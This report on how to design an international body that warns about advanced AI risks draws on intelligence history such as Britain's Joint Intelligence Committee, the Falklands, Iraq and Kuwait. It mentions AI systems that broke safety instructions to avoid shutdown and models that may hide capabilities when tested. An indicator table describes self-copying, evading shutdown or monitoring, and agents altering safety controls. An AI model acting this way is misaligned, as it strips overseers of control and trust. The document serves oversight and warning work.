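# How to design an international body that warns about advanced AI risks

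## What a warning body does and three ways to build one

A warning body's job is to tell decision-makers that a serious danger may be coming, early enough for them to act. States have kept such bodies for decades, mostly to warn of surprise attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) lists the United States' National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post that existed from 1978 to 2011, the Assessments Staff in Britain's Cabinet Office, and NATO's Intelligence Warning System. Governments are now setting up international bodies to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and scholars have proposed more. The United Nations General Assembly created one in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its first report in July 2026. Whether such bodies can warn as well as study depends largely on who sits on them, what evidence the members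 may see, and whose agreement they need before they can publish.

### Warning, assessment, forecasting and regulation

"Warning" has no settled meaning, even among people whose job is to warn. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) gives three definitions, drawing on decades of writing on the subject, consultations with eleven US intelligence staff and a workshop of about 25 more. Warning can mean the mission of finding threats, tracking them and reporting them in time for a response. It can also mean a single explicit and persuasive message that prompts a decision, or a habit of considering what could happen as well as what probably will.

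A warning, in the sense of a message, differs from an assessment, which is a considered judgement of what the evidence shows and may or may not contain a warning. A thorough survey of AI risks can be an excellent assessment and still leave the ministers who read it unsure whether anything has changed. By Proctor's definition, analysts who include a worrying line in a routine report and hope that somebody notices have not warned anyone.

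Forecasters try to say which outcome is most likely, or how likely each one is. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 5 per cent chance is saying it will probably not happen, but a warner may still alert a minister to that chance the same day. The skills overlap, though, and a service that never scores its predictions has no way to make them more accurate. *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz's review of a standard book on the subject, John Gentry and Joseph Gordon's *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), faults the book for dismissing prediction markets too quickly.

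A warning body can only inform those with the power to order a company to stop, such as regulators, and how hard it should push them is disputed. Gentry and Gordon's definition, which Gilmour quotes in an article on strategic warning, includes recommendations that leaders consider acting. Proctor found that much of the older literature agreed, but that serving officials mostly asked only that a warning prompt a decision, even a decision to do nothing. The weaker standard probably suits an international body better, since governments are unlikely to hand evidence to an organisation that tells them what to do. The UN panel already describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Henry Kissinger reputedly complained as US national security adviser, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me," and a body this restrained risks the same complaint.

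### The chain from evidence to action

For a warning to work, someone has to gather the evidence, judge what it means, put that judgement into words and deliver it to a person with authority, who then has to act. Proctor reports that the CIA has called this the "fragile chain of warning" because a break at any link can defeat the whole effort. Ikani groups the links under analysis, process and politics, and grades three episodes on each, from full success to complete failure.

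By 2015, American agencies knew which Russian hacking group had entered the Democratic National Committee's computers, but their warning did not reach the right people. When an FBI agent called the committee, the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk, and an employee who took a later call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, nine months after the first call, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails in July.

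Before COVID-19, British officials prepared for the wrong disease because the country's 2018 risk assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. When the virus arrived, officials had no protocols for sharing information, and warnings easily got lost.

Of Ikani's three cases, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 is the most relevant to an international body. The European Union has no power to collect intelligence itself and depends on what its member states share. Its delegation in Moscow still warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to respond to a Ukrainian agreement with the EU, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers urged their colleagues in the EU's highest foreign policy forum to take the danger seriously. Other officials attributed this to hawkishness, and several states with economic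 ties to Russia resisted the message. Ikani chose the cases to illustrate a scheme, so they cannot show how often each link fails, but they do show that a warning can have little effect even when the evidence is good and it reaches the right people.

Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a volume of sixteen case studies whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, divide warning failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect and report the threat; in a Type B failure, it does, but policymakers do not act. For example, US intelligence correctly warned in October 1990 that Yugoslavia was on the brink of collapse, but Manosevitz recounts that senior officials ignored the warning because it was unwelcome. Good design can do a great deal to reduce Type A failures. It can do less about Type B failures, mostly by making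 the body credible, so that recipients trust it and cannot plausibly say it is on somebody else's side.

### Principles of warning

Proctor draws seven principles from the literature and the consultations. Warning exists to counter surprise. It requires a distinct mindset and must be timely. It involves spotting new threats, ranking them, and tracking known ones. Warnings must be explicit and persuasive, and all of this depends on the relationship between those who warn and those who decide.

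An explicit warning goes to the person or office able to respond, and the recipient knows it is a warning. For this reason, several case studies collected by Grønning and Stenslie recommend a separate warning product.

Timing a warning is harder. Reginald Jones, who pioneered technical intelligence in the Second World War, wrote that a service must "bark at the right time". Early warnings rest on thin evidence, and after a few false alarms the recipients will ignore the next one. But if the service waits too long, countermeasures may no longer be possible. Ikani cites the last messages about Pearl Harbor, which arrived on the morning of the attack. Proctor describes a paradox in which the evidence is seldom clear enough to move anyone until most of the time to act has gone.

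Attention to possibilities is a partial remedy because it lets a body speak about a danger it thinks unlikely. It may also be the hardest principle for groups to follow, because people who must agree on a text usually find it easier to agree on the most likely outcome than on a remote and frightening one.

This advice comes from American military and intelligence practice, in which a briefer warns a few officials in private and sees them again the following week. A body that serves dozens of governments cannot build that kind of trust with each of them, and much of its work will be public. The advice on explicitness and timing still applies fairly well to AI, but the advice on persuasion applies less, so an international body will have to rely more on its members' standing and on showing its reasoning.

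### Why AI dangers are hard to warn about

The dangers come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One is misuse, because advanced systems may let novices commit fraud, mount cyberattacks or do harm with biotechnology. The other is loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown.

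A few companies hold most of the evidence. According to the panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. These firms largely design the safety tests for their own systems and set the level of risk at which they restrict a model's release. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Unlike an army massing on a border, which other countries can see in satellite pictures, an alarming test result may be invisible outside the firm.

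Current tests of AI models have serious flaws. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks (standardised tests of capability), so those benchmarks cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models have memorised the answers in training, and some may recognise that they are being tested and could then hide what they can do. A reassuring result is therefore weak evidence of safety, and competent scientists can disagree in good faith about what it means.

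Meanwhile the systems change within months. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. In July 2026 the panel reported a best score of 45 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard test, up from 8 per cent sixteen months earlier. The panel accepts that any snapshot of a field moving this fast will need revision. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, and the panel will also produce thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. If the doubling continues, the software tasks that leading systems can complete by then will be roughly three to six times as long as in July 2026.

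There may also be no enemy to watch. Intelligence services usually treat a threat as capability plus hostile intent. Proctor argues that this fails for pandemics and for complex systems, which can behave in ways that nobody in them wanted. Loss of control over AI is a similar case. Misuse does involve intent, but often that of people no service has reason to watch yet. The traditional advice is to plan around an opponent's capabilities when intentions are unclear, but the tests measure AI capabilities badly.

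The UN panel calls this bind the "evidence dilemma" in its July 2026 report. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. Proctor found a similar paradox in military warning, though there is less time in AI. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to more realistic tests, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would produce some of the evidence earlier, but a warning body would still have to decide how much evidence is enough when it sets its alarm threshold, the level of probability or evidence at which it issues a warning.

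### Three designs

Gentry and Gordon sorted the ways states have organised warning into six types, which Proctor lists: national leaders who act as their own analysts, systems in which every analyst counts as a warning analyst, separate warning organisations, hybrid organisations, whole-of-government systems, and no effective organisation. The typology describes states, so international bodies fit it only roughly.

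An assessment committee is a standing group of senior officials or experts that agrees on one authoritative judgement. Agencies or laboratories send in material, a secretariat (the permanent office that supports the members) drafts a text, and the members argue over it before issuing it in all their names. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee is a familiar example. Such a committee saves leaders from having to choose between rival reports. It is closest to the whole-of-government type, but where none of its contributors has warning as a main task, it depends in practice on every analyst being a warning analyst. Gentry and Gordon attack that arrangement, and Proctor also doubts that it works, because demand for current news crowds out slower dangers and each analyst may assume that somebody else will raise the alarm.

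A warning staff is a small permanent unit whose only task is to look for emerging dangers and report them. Its analysts choose indicators, which are observable events they would expect to see if a given danger were growing. They watch for these events and warn decision-makers when the signs accumulate. In the typology this is a separate organisation, or a hybrid if the staff works through analysts elsewhere. Gentry and Gordon want a small unit of senior analysts who are allowed to bypass the normal process for coordinating texts. Manosevitz objects that they do not discuss the pitfalls of such a unit, including groupthink and the selective use of evidence. Proctor thinks dedicated teams are more likely to keep possibilities in mind, but expects even hybrids to have disputes over responsibilities and to need more access to leaders than they will get.

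A multinational consensus assessment is published only when the participating states, or experts from many of them, agree to its text. Authors from many countries review the evidence and write a draft, and the participants then settle the wording. Some bodies require stricter agreement than others. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The UN panel on AI asks its expert members for a broad consensus but doesn't expect any of them to endorse every point. Governments that have agreed to a text will find it awkward to dismiss later, so this design is most promising against Type B failures. In the typology, it most closely resembles a whole-of-government system extended across many governments. A consensus body that issued assessments but never a warning would be classed as "no warning organisation", however good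 its science.

### Four tests

The first difficulty for every design is dissent. Some members will think the danger is greater or smaller than the agreed text says, and a minority can be right, as the Polish and Swedish ministers were in 2013. The body can publish such disagreement in a dissent note or let it drop out during drafting.

Secrecy may prevent a body from obtaining evidence that companies and governments will not publish, or from sharing that evidence once it has it. In July 2016 the US Director of National Intelligence was still saying publicly that the source of the hacking was uncertain. According to one account that Ikani cites, the agencies had kept quiet because they wanted to keep their evidence classified.

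National interests are unusually concentrated in AI. According to the UN panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most warnings about a particular frontier system will therefore concern a product from one of these two powerful states.

The risk of diluted language is that negotiators will weaken a warning until no reader needs to act on it.

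Speed affects all four. A dissenting member can hold up a text for months, and the quick ways to end the delay are to outvote the member or leave out the disputed point. Clearing secret material for more readers takes time, and so does checking it without the company's help. A government that dislikes a warning can prolong the drafting until the finding is out of date, without using a veto. Negotiators with a deadline may settle for wording that nobody objects to. But as Ikani notes, less time for analysis can mean less accuracy, and a false alarm would damage trust that a new international body has had little time to earn.

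## A central committee that agrees one assessment

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) has agreed assessments for ministers since 1936, and official inquiries have examined its mistakes in unusual public detail. It sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. It mostly produces assessments, but its duties include giving "early warning" of threats, and its published role makes the chair specifically responsible for ensuring that it does.

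### From question to minister

Once a year the committee decides what the intelligence agencies should look for. In the early 2000s it issued general guidance in the spring, and working groups reviewed particular subjects. A subcommittee combined their work over the summer, and the full committee approved the priorities in the autumn before ministers endorsed them. These priorities affect warning because agencies collect less on low-ranked countries, which leaves the people who write assessments with less information.

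Ministers, departments or the committee's own organisation can request individual assessments. The UK Government's *National Intelligence Machinery* (2001), a public booklet, describes the next steps. A permanent Assessments Staff, whose members are on loan from various departments, drafts the assessment from secret reports, diplomatic telegrams and the press. A Current Intelligence Group of subject specialists from across government then reviews the draft.

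The text then goes to the committee, which meets every week. In 2001 its members were the heads of the three intelligence agencies, the chief of the Assessments Staff, and senior officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the Treasury and the trade department. Once the committee approves a text, it goes to ministers and senior officials. In urgent cases the staff can produce an immediate assessment instead.

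The procedure has changed little since. The supporting office, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, usually writes the assessments, and its head also chairs the committee. The current chair answers to the prime minister, according to his official Cabinet Office profile, *Adrian Bird CB*.

### What the design buys

A government that hears from one committee cannot easily choose the agency whose view it prefers. Members who have argued over a text have some reason to support it. Under the committee's rules, they should also alert their ministers to any assessment that seems to call for action.

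Sharing sources has also helped. In 2004 Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. His review is remembered for Iraq, but it also covered Iran, Libya, North Korea and the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and judged all four to be successes to some degree. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the official reply to Butler, quotes his explanation that agencies and departments worked closely together, and that their teams had access to the available intelligence and made the most of each clue. Butler was praising the whole system, of which the committee is only one part.

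The third advantage is access to decision-makers. The JIC's chair can go straight to the prime minister, whereas the FBI's 2015 warning reached a help desk.

In February 2003 the committee warned that invading Iraq would heighten the threat from Al Qaida. It had given the same warning in October 2002 and did so again in March 2003. Eliza Manningham-Buller, who then ran the domestic Security Service, later told the Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation that reported in 2016, that ministers who read these assessments could "have had no doubt" about the risk. She also thought the number of plots that followed confirmed the warning. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told the inquiry that he had known of the February assessment and thought it would be wrong to back down because of terrorism. Most of the officials Proctor consulted believed that a warning need only prompt a decision, and by that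 standard this one succeeded.

### Late warnings: Czechoslovakia and the Falklands

At the start of the 1980s Douglas Nicoll, a former codebreaker, reviewed how well the committee had warned of foreign aggression, including the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. More than 25,000 troops from the Soviet Union and its allies entered the country for manoeuvres that summer, and the last of them did not leave until 3 August. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Joint Intelligence Committee* quotes the JIC's view at the time that Soviet intervention could not be "altogether excluded" but was "unlikely". The committee thought sending in tanks would be counterproductive for Moscow. A quarter of a million troops invaded later in August.

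Nicoll found that the committee kept making the same errors. It assumed that foreign leaders would weigh costs and benefits much as British officials would, which he called mirror-imaging. It also assumed that those leaders saw the situation as its own analysts did, which he called "transferred judgement". And it tended to keep a view it had formed early in a crisis despite evidence against it. A lone analyst can make the first two errors as easily as a committee can. The third is probably worse in a committee, because changing an agreed text means reopening a bargain between departments, and a member who wants to change it has to persuade colleagues who have already endorsed it.

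Minutes of the Joint Intelligence Committee (1982) record that the committee "was alert to the lessons to be learnt from Nicoll". The minutes are from its ninth meeting of the year. Since it met weekly, that was probably about a month before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims.

The committee had last assessed that threat in full in July 1981. It expected Argentina to start with diplomatic and economic pressure. It added that if Argentina lost hope of gaining the islands peacefully, there would be a high risk of force, possibly without warning, and that it could not discount a full-scale invasion. This was a good list of possibilities, but nobody updated it. The Current Intelligence Group for Latin America met 18 times between July 1981 and March 1982 without discussing the Falklands. Officials considered a new assessment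 at least four times and, until March, decided each time that its conclusions would be much the same.

Meanwhile Argentina was demanding monthly negotiations on sovereignty, and on 1 March 1982 its government publicly claimed the right to choose another course if the talks failed. Staff began a new assessment that month to present at a meeting of senior ministers planned for 16 March, but the meeting did not take place and they never finished the paper. On 31 March the committee's organisation hurriedly assessed a related dispute on the island of South Georgia and concluded that Argentina did not want to be the first to use force. That evening the defence secretary learned of intelligence that Argentina would invade on 2 April, which it did.

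Lord Franks, who led the official inquiry, concluded in his January 1983 report that nobody could have foreseen the invasion earlier, because Argentina's rulers probably gave the order only on 31 March or 1 April. He still found the assessment machinery "too passive". He doubted that its staff had given enough weight to Argentina's press campaign, which was less reassuring than the secret intelligence. The committee's chair was then normally a senior official from the Foreign Office, which was conducting the negotiations. Franks wanted a full-time chair with a more critical and independent role.

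A warning could have been useful without naming the day of the invasion. Surface ships needed about three weeks to reach the islands, so a deterrent force had to sail by about 5 March to arrive in time. An assessment that week reporting that Argentina's position had hardened would have let ministers decide whether to send one while there was still time. Franks declined to say that they would have acted on it, or that acting would have prevented the war. But whether a new paper would reach a different conclusion was a poor test of whether to write one. Even if the July judgement was still correct, its readers might need to know that the condition for war it described was being met.

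### Overconfidence: Iraq

The committee made the opposite mistake on Iraq. By September 2002 it judged that Iraq had a chemical and biological weapons capability and was producing more agents. After the March 2003 invasion, investigators found no such weapons programmes and no significant stockpiles.

*A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) uses Butler's findings to trace how the judgement hardened. The Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency, had six human sources on Iraq. Two were sound, two were sound only when they reported what they knew at first hand, and two were bad. The two sound ones tended to give a less worrying picture than the others. In May 2001 the committee based a judgement about nuclear work on two reports from new sources, neither of whom had direct, current knowledge. In its assessment of 9 September 2002, the committee admitted that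 intelligence was limited, yet the assessment was much firmer than earlier ones. Butler was struck by how little evidence supported the firmer view.

The committee's earlier mistakes are part of the explanation. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that earlier assessments had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and Butler saw signs that the committee had over-reacted to past errors. Worst-case estimates lost their caveats as one paper drew on another. Davies describes groupthink, in which members begin to look for what they expect to find, as a long-recognised risk of the committee's collegial way of working.

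One expert, Brian Jones, a weapons analyst in the Defence Intelligence Staff, did object to a draft of the government's forthcoming dossier on Iraq. He told his line manager that his team had seen no intelligence that "shows" Iraq had made chemical agents since 1998, although he thought Iraq probably had. A senior official overruled him, partly because of a new report that Jones was not allowed to read because its source was too sensitive. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that source's reports in July 2003.

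The structure of the committee made this easier. Its members represent departments, so a specialist's doubts reach the committee only if the specialist's own managers pass them on. The committee may have all the sources on paper but lack the person who can judge them. In US intelligence estimates, by comparison, agencies can record their dissent in the text.

The Iraq Inquiry added that neither the committee nor the policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes. They treated Iraq's denials as further evidence of concealment. By February 2003 international inspectors had found little and were reporting that Iraq was cooperating more. The inquiry thought the committee should have formally reconsidered its judgements then, or in early March at the latest. It also blamed the committee for not making clear to Blair that the intelligence had not settled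 the matter "beyond doubt".

Publication made things worse because the dossier appeared in September 2002 under the committee's authority but without the committee's usual warnings about the limits of the evidence. Butler concluded that readers had given the intelligence more weight than it could support. The inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text, so the committee had not obviously lost its independence. But it had agreed to help make a case, and its reputation for caution made that case more persuasive.

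### The reforms and whether they worked

Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1984) that her government had carried out both of Franks's recommendations. It had reviewed the assessment machinery, including how information from outside the intelligence agencies reached it, and the chair was now a full-time official in the Cabinet Office.

Butler wanted a committee chair who had dealt with ministers at a very senior level and who was "demonstrably beyond influence, and thus probably in his last post". The government accepted this. It also enlarged the Assessments Staff by about a third and gave it a standing team to challenge draft assessments and to coordinate regular papers on unstable countries and on serious threats expected in the coming year. Other changes made it easier to show sensitive reports to the experts who could judge them.

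Each assessment now carries a box describing the evidence behind it. The committee's minutes record minority views, and if members cannot agree, the chair puts a dissent note on the front of the assessment. In 2005 the government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis, whose team now maintains the PHIA Yardstick, a standard scale that assigns probability ranges to words. On this scale "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent. Ministers in 1968 had no such scale, and could have taken "unlikely" to mean one chance in three or one in fifty.

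The evidence that officials adopted these reforms is stronger than the evidence that the reforms improved the committee's judgement. John Scarlett, who chaired the committee in 2002, testified in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* that every assessment since Butler had carried the box on its front page. But the assessments are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot compare their accuracy before and after the reforms. Earlier lessons and reforms did not prevent later failures. Nicoll's lessons were in the committee's minutes before the Falklands, and in 2002 the committee had the full-time chair that Franks had asked for. Each set of reforms addressed the previous failure, but the next failure took a different form. The probability scale makes a judgement clearer but no more likely to be right.

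### A version for AI

An international committee on this model would need to be small, with about ten members, because a body with a seat for every government could not argue over a draft every week. The obvious members are the heads of the government bodies that test AI models, along with a few officials who deal with cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps some independent scientists. The International AI Safety Report, in which a chair leads an international group of writers, already has some features of this design.

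It would be safer to question the companies' scientists as witnesses, and have them leave before the members settle the text, than to give the companies seats. The decision is hard because developers hold most of the evidence about AI, and Britain's committee includes the agencies that collect the secrets. But those agencies report on somebody else, while a developer on the committee would be helping to approve a judgement about its own product.

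Butler's standard for the chair would also suit an AI body. The chair should have no ministry or company to go back to, and enough standing that a minister will take their call. Most people who know frontier AI well have worked for a developer or might want to, so the realistic choice may be a scientist near the end of a career or a senior official with strong technical deputies.

The drafting staff should be able to rerun a company's safety test as well as read the result. They would also need a rule for revising old assessments. The July 1981 assessment was almost nine months old when Argentina invaded the Falklands. At the doubling rate the UN panel cites, the systems described in an AI assessment that old could complete software tasks at most half as long as those current systems can complete. Staff should have to reissue a judgement after a fixed number of months, or as soon as a condition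 named in it occurs, even if its conclusions stay the same.

A challenge team would be especially useful because the error over Iraq could easily recur. Knowing that models may hide what they can do, a committee could come to treat every clean test result as a sign of concealment, so that no result could lower its estimate of the danger. The challenge team should make the members write down beforehand which findings would reassure them and which would alarm them. It should also watch for the mistake Franks suspected, in which confidential material reassures the committee while the public signs get worse. In AI, that material would be a developer's private test results.

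Much of the committee's work would have to be public, as the Iraq dossier was. The Iraq Inquiry recommended keeping the assessment of intelligence separate from the argument for a policy. An AI committee could follow this recommendation by publishing its own text, including the caveats, and refusing to endorse any government's case for or against regulation.

The British model depends most on having a single government above it. JIC members work for the same prime minister, who can tell an agency to share what it has. Even so, the Secret Intelligence Service kept a crucial report from the defence analysts best able to judge it. Nobody could order the members of an international committee to share. Each country would decide which of its secrets the others could see, so some members might know that the agreed judgement was incomplete but be unable to say why.

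The international body would also lack a single recipient for its warnings. A warning to the British prime minister reaches someone who can call the relevant ministers together the same day. A warning about a frontier model would go to many governments, perhaps only one of which has legal power over the developer. The members could partly make up for this by having each government name an office that must receive warnings and reply by a set date, but a government could reply without deciding what to do.

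A committee drawn from several countries might be more likely than the JIC to notice mirror-imaging, because officials from one capital tend to share assumptions about how other people behave. The advantage is smaller if the members all come from the same few laboratories and research communities, since they may then share assumptions about AI, much as British officials did about Moscow.

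## A dedicated warning staff

A dedicated warning staff has no routine reporting to do first, so it is less likely than Britain's committee to neglect a danger such as the threat to the Falklands. The United States has run several kinds of warning staff since the 1950s.

### From the Watch Committee to the warning officer

In January 1950 the US Army decided that an informal network of officers checking for signs of Soviet attack was not enough, and it revived a State Department proposal for a Watch Committee. The deputy director of central intelligence chaired the committee, which brought together senior officers from the main intelligence agencies. Its permanent staff of 25, the National Indications Center, kept a duty officer on watch day and night.

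Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an early insider account, describes the weekly routine. The staff circulated an agenda on Monday, and each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee spent two or three hours on the evidence and wrote its conclusions at the table. The agencies corrected a draft of the full report on Thursday, and the printed version went out on Friday. Patton admitted that the routine was ponderous, but thought it had taught the agencies to settle disagreements quickly. In a crisis, a conclusion sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the members were summoned.

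Since the staff served a committee, the need for agreement weakened its reports. The CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) describes the reform that followed years of criticism. On 3 March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts, on loan from the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and two other intelligence agencies, replaced the old system. The new staff would ask the agencies for contributions but could publish its own interpretation. It would note major disagreements to avoid the "least common denominator approach" of the past. Its warnings normally went through the director of central intelligence, but when time was short the head of the staff could write directly to the president. The agencies had to send the staff all relevant information from every source.

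An international staff would want the same powers. It could probably get the rights to draft freely and to address leaders directly if governments agreed to both at the start. The right to information would be much harder to get, because no one has authority over all the governments involved as the president had over the American agencies.

Both American staffs had a narrow task. *Watchman for All Seasons*, a 1969 article by Euan Davis, describes the Watch Committee's main concern as preparations for an attack on the United States, its forces abroad or its allies. The 1975 staff watched China, North Korea, and the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. A staff with a short list of enemies can more easily know what to look for, but it has no duty to notice anything else.

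The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose job was to warn national leaders, from 1978 until the government abolished the post in 2011. According to Gentry and Gordon, the country has since relied on every analyst to warn. ASPI Strategist's *Australia needs a national centre for strategic warning intelligence* (2024) proposes a small, dedicated centre inside Australia's Office of National Intelligence, with staff on loan from several agencies and a head who is independent of all of them.

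### Watching for indicators

The staff begins by naming a danger precisely and describing the ways it could come about. It then lists indicators for each of them. Patton defined an indicator as a major step that the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war, and an indication as evidence that it had taken that step. Civil defence preparations were an indicator, for example, and American diplomats in Moscow would have had an indication if they found underground stations closed and fire engines missing from their usual places.

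Patton's colleagues sorted indicators into four stages. The earliest, such as an intensified effort to build a particular military capability, did not commit a country to war. The latest were steps so urgent and costly that a government would hardly take them unless it meant to fight. The staff looked for patterns across the indicators, and when they found one, they told collectors in the field which further signs to look for.

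Proctor found that published criteria for a good indicator largely agree on six qualities. It should be timely, appearing while there is still time to act, and observable, with somebody in a position to see it. It should be valid, with a real connection to the danger, and reliable, so that different observers read it in the same way. It should also be stable, keeping the same meaning over time, and unique, pointing to this danger rather than to several others.

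The staff also records what is normal, so that it can recognise a change. The US Defense Department's warning network uses four alert levels, called watch conditions. Level 4 means the environment could produce a crisis, level 3 that a crisis is possible, level 2 that it is probable and level 1 that it is imminent. The level rises when events meet criteria the staff set beforehand. Proctor points out that if the staff speaks only when the level changes, a long silence may suggest that nobody is watching. But if it reports every small shift, readers will stop paying attention.

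Finally, the staff issues an explicit warning, worded to match the evidence. Patton describes a progression from a general sense of unease, to a conditional warning to leaders that war may be imminent if certain further events occur, to an unconditional statement that an attack is coming.

Patton acknowledged the limits of the method. Lists quickly went out of date, and his colleagues had not produced a satisfactory one for missiles, which had sharply reduced the time between a decision to attack and the attack. They hoped to learn what to look for from experience with America's own missiles. The method was also weak in local crises, where an army might be fully in position before its government had decided what to do.

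Warning about AI is more like warning about missiles than about armies, because a dangerous change may involve few steps that outsiders can see. Experts disagree about whether indicators suit computer-based threats. Manosevitz reports that Gentry and Gordon thought indicator lists were hard to apply to cyber issues, while ASPI Strategist describes the method as proven there, provided the indicators are predictable, unambiguous and possible to collect. Proctor found little formal research on the method's shortcomings, so anyone applying it to AI would be partly experimenting.

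### An example for AI

Suppose the staff names the danger that, within two years, a developer will be unable to stop one of its AI agents, which will keep running on computers it has no permission to use. The staff might list four indicators.

| Indicator | Evidence the staff would accept | Weakest mark |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models can copy themselves to outside computers and keep running without human help | Government testers see a model complete the whole sequence in a sealed network | Stable: the tests and the models keep changing |
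| Models evade shutdown or monitoring more often in ordinary use, at more than one developer | Incident reports that the staff can check against the developers' logs | Observable: the developers hold the logs |
| Models break safety rules more often in disguised tests than in obvious ones | Paired tests in which only the disguise differs | Reliable: testers may disagree about which tests a model recognised |
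| Developers let AI agents change safety controls without a person's approval | Audits, and interviews with current and former employees | Unique: a firm may do this to save time, with harmless results |

None of these indicators would justify a high alert alone. The first concerns what a system can do, the second and third concern how it tends to behave, and the fourth concerns whether anyone would catch it misbehaving. Systems have already violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown, so the second indicator has to measure a rise above a recorded baseline.

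The staff might move from level 4 to level 3 when any one indicator passed a limit set in advance, and ask the developer for its logs. If the first two indicators passed their limits together, the staff could move to level 2 and send an explicit warning to the government with authority over the developer. The warning would name the decision required, such as cutting the agents' access to outside networks, and the date after which that decision would no longer be useful. Level 1 would mean an agent had begun to spread and the developer was struggling to contain it.

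These limits are illustrative, and the staff would have to revise them every few months as the systems improved. The staff would also need a separate list of indicators for misuse, because a novice who uses AI to make a pathogen would trigger none of the four above. Proctor advises treating paths as separate threats when their timing and consequences differ greatly.

### Kuwait, July 1990

On 17 July 1990 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, publicly denounced the oil policies of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. The same day, US agencies received their first unconfirmed reports of Iraqi troops gathering in the south. Two days later they received reports that two divisions were moving into position near the Kuwaiti border. Over the previous year American analysts had repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because it needed several years to recover from its long war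 with Iran. They rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it.

Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, disagreed with that view. Mitzel (1997), who interviewed Allen, reports in *When Will We Listen?* that Allen judged a week before the invasion that Iraq was going to attack. He relied mainly on images showing the location and number of Iraqi troops. The force was much larger than Iraq needed for a limited land grab to take Kuwait's share of a border oilfield.

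A chronology released by the Department of Defense (1996) records that US intelligence warned the administration on 27 or 28 July that Iraq "may invade Kuwait". That wording could fit a probability of 5 per cent or 95 per cent, but Mitzel reports that Allen thought the invasion was coming. Iraq switched on its air defence radars on 29 July and invaded on 2 August.

Allen could not convince the president's national security team. Its members relied on Arab leaders who knew Saddam personally and thought he was bluffing. As late as 31 July, King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt were offering reassurance. James Baker, the secretary of state, later wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests could have foreseen a full-scale invasion". This is close to the mirror-imaging that Nicoll had found in British assessments a decade earlier. Allen told Mitzel that analysts often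 explain away a break in a country's behaviour as irrational, or miss it because they see events through their own side's expectations.

The evidence of an attack improved as Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait approached, which Grabo's *Strategic Warning* says many people expect to happen before any attack. But Iraq would also have put a large army on the border if it had wanted to bluff convincingly. Mitzel argues that Saddam's speeches alone should have made the attack look almost certain by 17 July. That claim is too strong, because Mitzel chose the speeches knowing what followed and did not count the threats that were never carried out.

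Allen's separate post let him reach a judgement that his colleagues' shared assumption had discouraged, but it gave him no similar advantage in persuading others. Leaders could treat his warning as one official's opinion and weigh it against the views of most analysts and two friendly heads of state.

### Yugoslavia, October 1990

The US intelligence agencies all agreed on the warning about Yugoslavia. It came from a National Intelligence Estimate, which several agencies review separately and then go through together line by line. According to *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), Marten van Heuven, the senior intelligence officer for Europe, commissioned the estimate in spring 1990, after a conference of government and outside experts had noted a danger of civil war. The first drafter concluded that the country would muddle through because its army officers would not let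 it collapse. Van Heuven had visited Belgrade and was not persuaded, so he gave the job to someone else.

The final text, the National Foreign Intelligence Board's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), appeared on 18 October. It predicted that Yugoslavia would stop working as a federation within a year and would probably break up within two. According to an extract in the Office of the Historian's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*, the text called a full-scale war between the republics "unlikely" but predicted bitter and lasting violence between communities. It gave no percentages for these judgements. No agency recorded a dissent.

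By June 1991 Slovenia was preparing to declare independence. The estimate correctly predicted the break-up and Serbia's part in it, but it wrongly expected the main fighting to be in Kosovo and underestimated how fast the country would descend into civil war. It mentioned the danger in Bosnia but did not foresee how central Bosnia would be to the war.

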